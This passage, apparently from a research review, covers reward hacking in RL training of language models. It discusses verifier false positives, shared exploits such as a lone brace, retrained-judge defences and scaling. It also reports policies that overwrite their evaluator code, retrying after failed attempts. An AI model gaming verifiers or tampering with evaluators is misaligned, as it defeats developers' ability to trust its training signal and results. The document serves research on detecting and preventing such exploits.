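This formula describes only one part of the update, and Li and colleagues found that other parts were about as large. In the GRPO runs, the wrong string began to gain probability when about 27% of problems accepted it, although the pass rate started at about 48%. One likely reason is that the policy's earlier training had included the string on the problems that accepted it, so when a quarter of the problems accepted the string, 68% of its probability was on those problems. In a control experiment where the string's probability started out spread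 almost evenly over all the problems, training at the learning rate used for the main results suppressed the string unless every problem accepted it.

Li and colleagues confirmed the role of shared parameters by giving each problem its own copy of the transformer. The number of problems that accepted the string then made almost no difference. Even when every problem accepted it, the separate copies reached 95.9% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for the shared policy.

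A KL penalty did not solve the problem. It kept the mix of right and wrong accepted answers close to the original model's, which also removed the useful suppression. With separate strings, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The most practical result is that fixing a bug shared across problems first can help more than fixing the same number of errors specific to single problems. Li and colleagues made the verifier accept one wrong string for all 64 problems, plus a different wrong string for each problem. One patch removed the shared string and another removed the 64 separate ones, so each fixed 64 errors. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the first patch and 90.9% with the second. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The training reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it would not have revealed the difference.

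In a mathematics verifier, a lone brace that a model-based check accepts on any problem is like the shared string, while a wrong entry in the answer key is like a separate string. The results are another reason to fix the brace exploit first. They also suggest that adding problems with a stricter check could suppress an exploit, but only if the policy tries the exploit on those problems. If a bug affects every problem whose answer is a set, the policy may learn to exploit it only on those problems, and adding integer problems would do little to stop it.

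These implications are tentative because Li and colleagues did not test their explanation on a full-sized language model. They planted the wrong strings, and each response had only two characters, whereas a language model's exploit is often a general way of writing a response, with wording that varies from problem to problem.

### Why some accepted errors never spread

Zhang's coding study is the best evidence against the idea that false positives always grow. It found no growth over 400 steps with the original MBPP tests. To check whether those runs were too short, Zhang trained two other models for 800 steps, with three seeds for each set of tests.

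The analysis focused on groups in which every program that passed the original tests failed the larger test set. In such groups, only false positives receive positive advantage. In the original runs, these groups made up 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program. If the policy were learning to exploit the tests, that share should have risen.

It stayed flat in both models, with an average change of about −0.01 percentage points per 100 steps. The evidence is fairly strong for deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct, where the experiment could reliably detect a rise of about 3.4 points over the whole run. It is weaker for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where a four-point rise would probably have gone unnoticed. Both models trained on the same 250 problems as before, so the longer runs don't show what happens on a wider range of problems.

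The errors did not grow, in part because most of them occurred on particular problems. On problems that an audit had flagged before training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs in the original Qwen runs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. The policy also found no single program to repeat. On the problem with the largest persistent source of errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

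The reward also did not favor the errors over correct programs, because a correct program and a false positive in the same group get the same advantage. The mistakes also predated training. For nine of eleven persistent sources of error, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained model's false positives as among the trained model's. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected existing mistakes rather than teaching the policy new ones.

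This roughly fits the account in *Wrong the Same Way*, because each error was useful on only one problem. But under that account, training should suppress such errors, and in Zhang's runs they mostly persisted. Differences in models, learning rates or the errors themselves could explain the discrepancy. Li and colleagues call the connection a hypothesis.

Errors of this kind are easier to find before training than rare exploits are. Zhang's audit sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which problems would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would have removed about half of the false positives. A developer could run a similar audit on mathematics problems.

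### How far researchers have tested defences

Li, Wu and Liu (2025) report the most thorough test of a retrained verifier in *AdvJudge-Zero*. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter judge to reject short strings that it had wrongly accepted, then used it to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers. On problems from MATH, five of ten runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the retrained one. The average number of wrong answers accepted per run fell from 655 to 42.

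The retrained judge also resisted an exploit that its training examples had not targeted. Most of the original judge's false positives were empty responses. Over 20 runs on two datasets, the number of empty responses accepted fell from 11,594 with the original judge to 74 with the retrained one. This is encouraging evidence of generalization, although a rule requiring an answer would have rejected them all with almost no computation. Two of the ten MATH runs with the retrained judge still drifted towards very short responses.

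The table compares this test with others from earlier sections.

| Defence | Study | Policy size (parameters) | Run length | Repeats | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge retrained on exploits | *AdvJudge-Zero* | 0.5 billion | 500 steps | 10 seeds on each of two datasets | No collapses, versus 5 of 10 and 3 of 10 with the original judge |
| Verdict-only verifier behind rules | Huang and colleagues | 7 billion | 550 steps | One run | No sign of exploitation |
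| Verifier updated at every step | *Cooper* | 1 and 1.5 billion | About 195 steps | Two models | Accuracy rose; it collapsed with a fixed verifier |
| Trusted verifier on some steps | Egashira and colleagues | 1.7 and 7 billion | 500 steps | Two models | Preventing collapse took a trusted check every second step |
| Second check on renamed puzzles | Helff and colleagues | 7 billion | About 500 steps | One run | Gap between rewards stayed near zero |
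| Correction from audits | Moya and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 20 rounds | 5 seeds | 95% to 97% correct, versus 2% without it |

None of these tests went beyond 550 steps or seven billion parameters. They also differed greatly in how many responses the verifier checked, which the step counts don't show. Each run in *AdvJudge-Zero* generated 8,000 responses, slightly fewer than a single iteration in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Ten runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 26%. The retrained judge has the best evidence from repeated runs, but the verdict-only verifier has checked many more responses, all in one run.

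Longer tests could give different results. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the reward came from the policy's own answers or confidence, with no answer key. On large training sets, all of these rewards led to collapse, even the most stable one by about step 1,000. A verifier with an answer key should be more reliable, but these experiments show that a run can look stable for hundreds of steps and then fail.

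A verifier that holds up in one setup may also fail in another. Huang and colleagues found no exploitation when they used general-verifier behind a rule-based check. When *AdvJudge-Zero* used general-verifier as the reward, all five runs collapsed. The policy learned to submit solutions that stopped before reaching an answer, and the verifier generated the missing answer and approved it. In Huang and colleagues' setup, the verifier judged an extracted answer, so it had less opportunity to complete an unfinished solution.

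Evidence from larger policies is limited. Gupta and Joshi found that the policies in the studies they reviewed rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters. Baldo and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter counselor found new exploits after they retrained its reward model. *Ring-Zero* trained a 104-billion-parameter model, but its comparison of format rules did not concern wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

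### Do stronger policies exploit more or less?

A stronger policy might exploit a verifier less because it can earn the reward by solving the problem. Suppose that on one problem the policy gives the correct answer with probability c and an accepted exploit with probability h. For a simple policy with a separate parameter for each response, *Wrong the Same Way* and Moya and colleagues both derive a formula for how the two compete. The logarithm of h/c changes at a rate proportional to

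(1 − c − h) × (h − c)

Training favors whichever is already more common, the correct answer or the exploit. If the policy solves the problem 40% of the time and uses the exploit 1% of the time, the product is −0.23, so the exploit becomes less common relative to the correct answer. If the policy solves the problem only 0.1% of the time and still uses the exploit 1% of the time, the product is +0.009, so the exploit slowly becomes relatively more common. This helps explain why exploitation occurred only on hard problems in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, and why adding easier problems made it less common in Wong and colleagues' experiments. The formula is only a guide, because the Adam optimizer can let an exploit overtake a correct answer that was initially more common.

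*AdvJudge-Zero* compares two policy sizes directly, but with only three runs of the larger one. With the original judge, the 7-billion-parameter policy solved more MATH problems than the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and 85% of its accepted answers were correct, compared with 52.5%. The judge still accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in the larger policy's three runs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the median for the smaller policy was 168, so the larger policy did not clearly have fewer wrong answers accepted in a typical run. It did avoid the extreme runs that raised the smaller policy's average to 655. But half of the smaller policy's runs also stayed below the threshold for collapse, so three runs of that policy would all do so by chance one time in eight.

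The opposing argument is that a stronger policy can produce a wider range of responses, including wrong answers that are harder to recognize. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Zhang found a similar pattern in code when two advanced models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, read programs to tell correct ones from false positives. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.89 and 0.79 on programs from a small model, but each scored only between 0.59 and 0.64 on programs written by itself or the other advanced model. The two sets contained different programs, so the strength of the model that wrote them may not explain the whole gap.

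Model size alone predicts exploitation poorly. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, two Qwen models began to exploit a test program after learning from examples that included a few exploits, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted. What a model has already learned to write may matter more than its size.

On a fixed set of problems, the first argument is probably stronger, because correct answers replace exploits as the policy improves. But developers usually switch to harder problems once a policy solves nearly all of the old ones. A strong policy that solves 10% of the new set has as few correct answers competing with an exploit as a weaker policy that solved 10% of the old set, and it can write more convincing wrong answers.

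When a verifier only checks whether two integers are equal, a stronger policy's greater ability helps it only to guess the answer or solve the problem. A model-based verifier that reads formulas or whole solutions is more exposed to exploitation, so passing a test with a small policy is weak evidence that it is safe for a larger one.

### Policies that can use tools

A policy that can run code may be able to read the answer key or change the verifier, and better answer checking does not prevent this. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and Tang in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. The model eventually exploited this in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. In such experiments, the policy's early attempts to tamper with the evaluator failed, and it stopped trying for a while before trying again and succeeding. A period without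 tampering is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator is secure.

Developers should run the verifier and store the answer key outside the policy's environment, and pass the verifier only the final response. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of tool-using agents in which securing the graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks solved.
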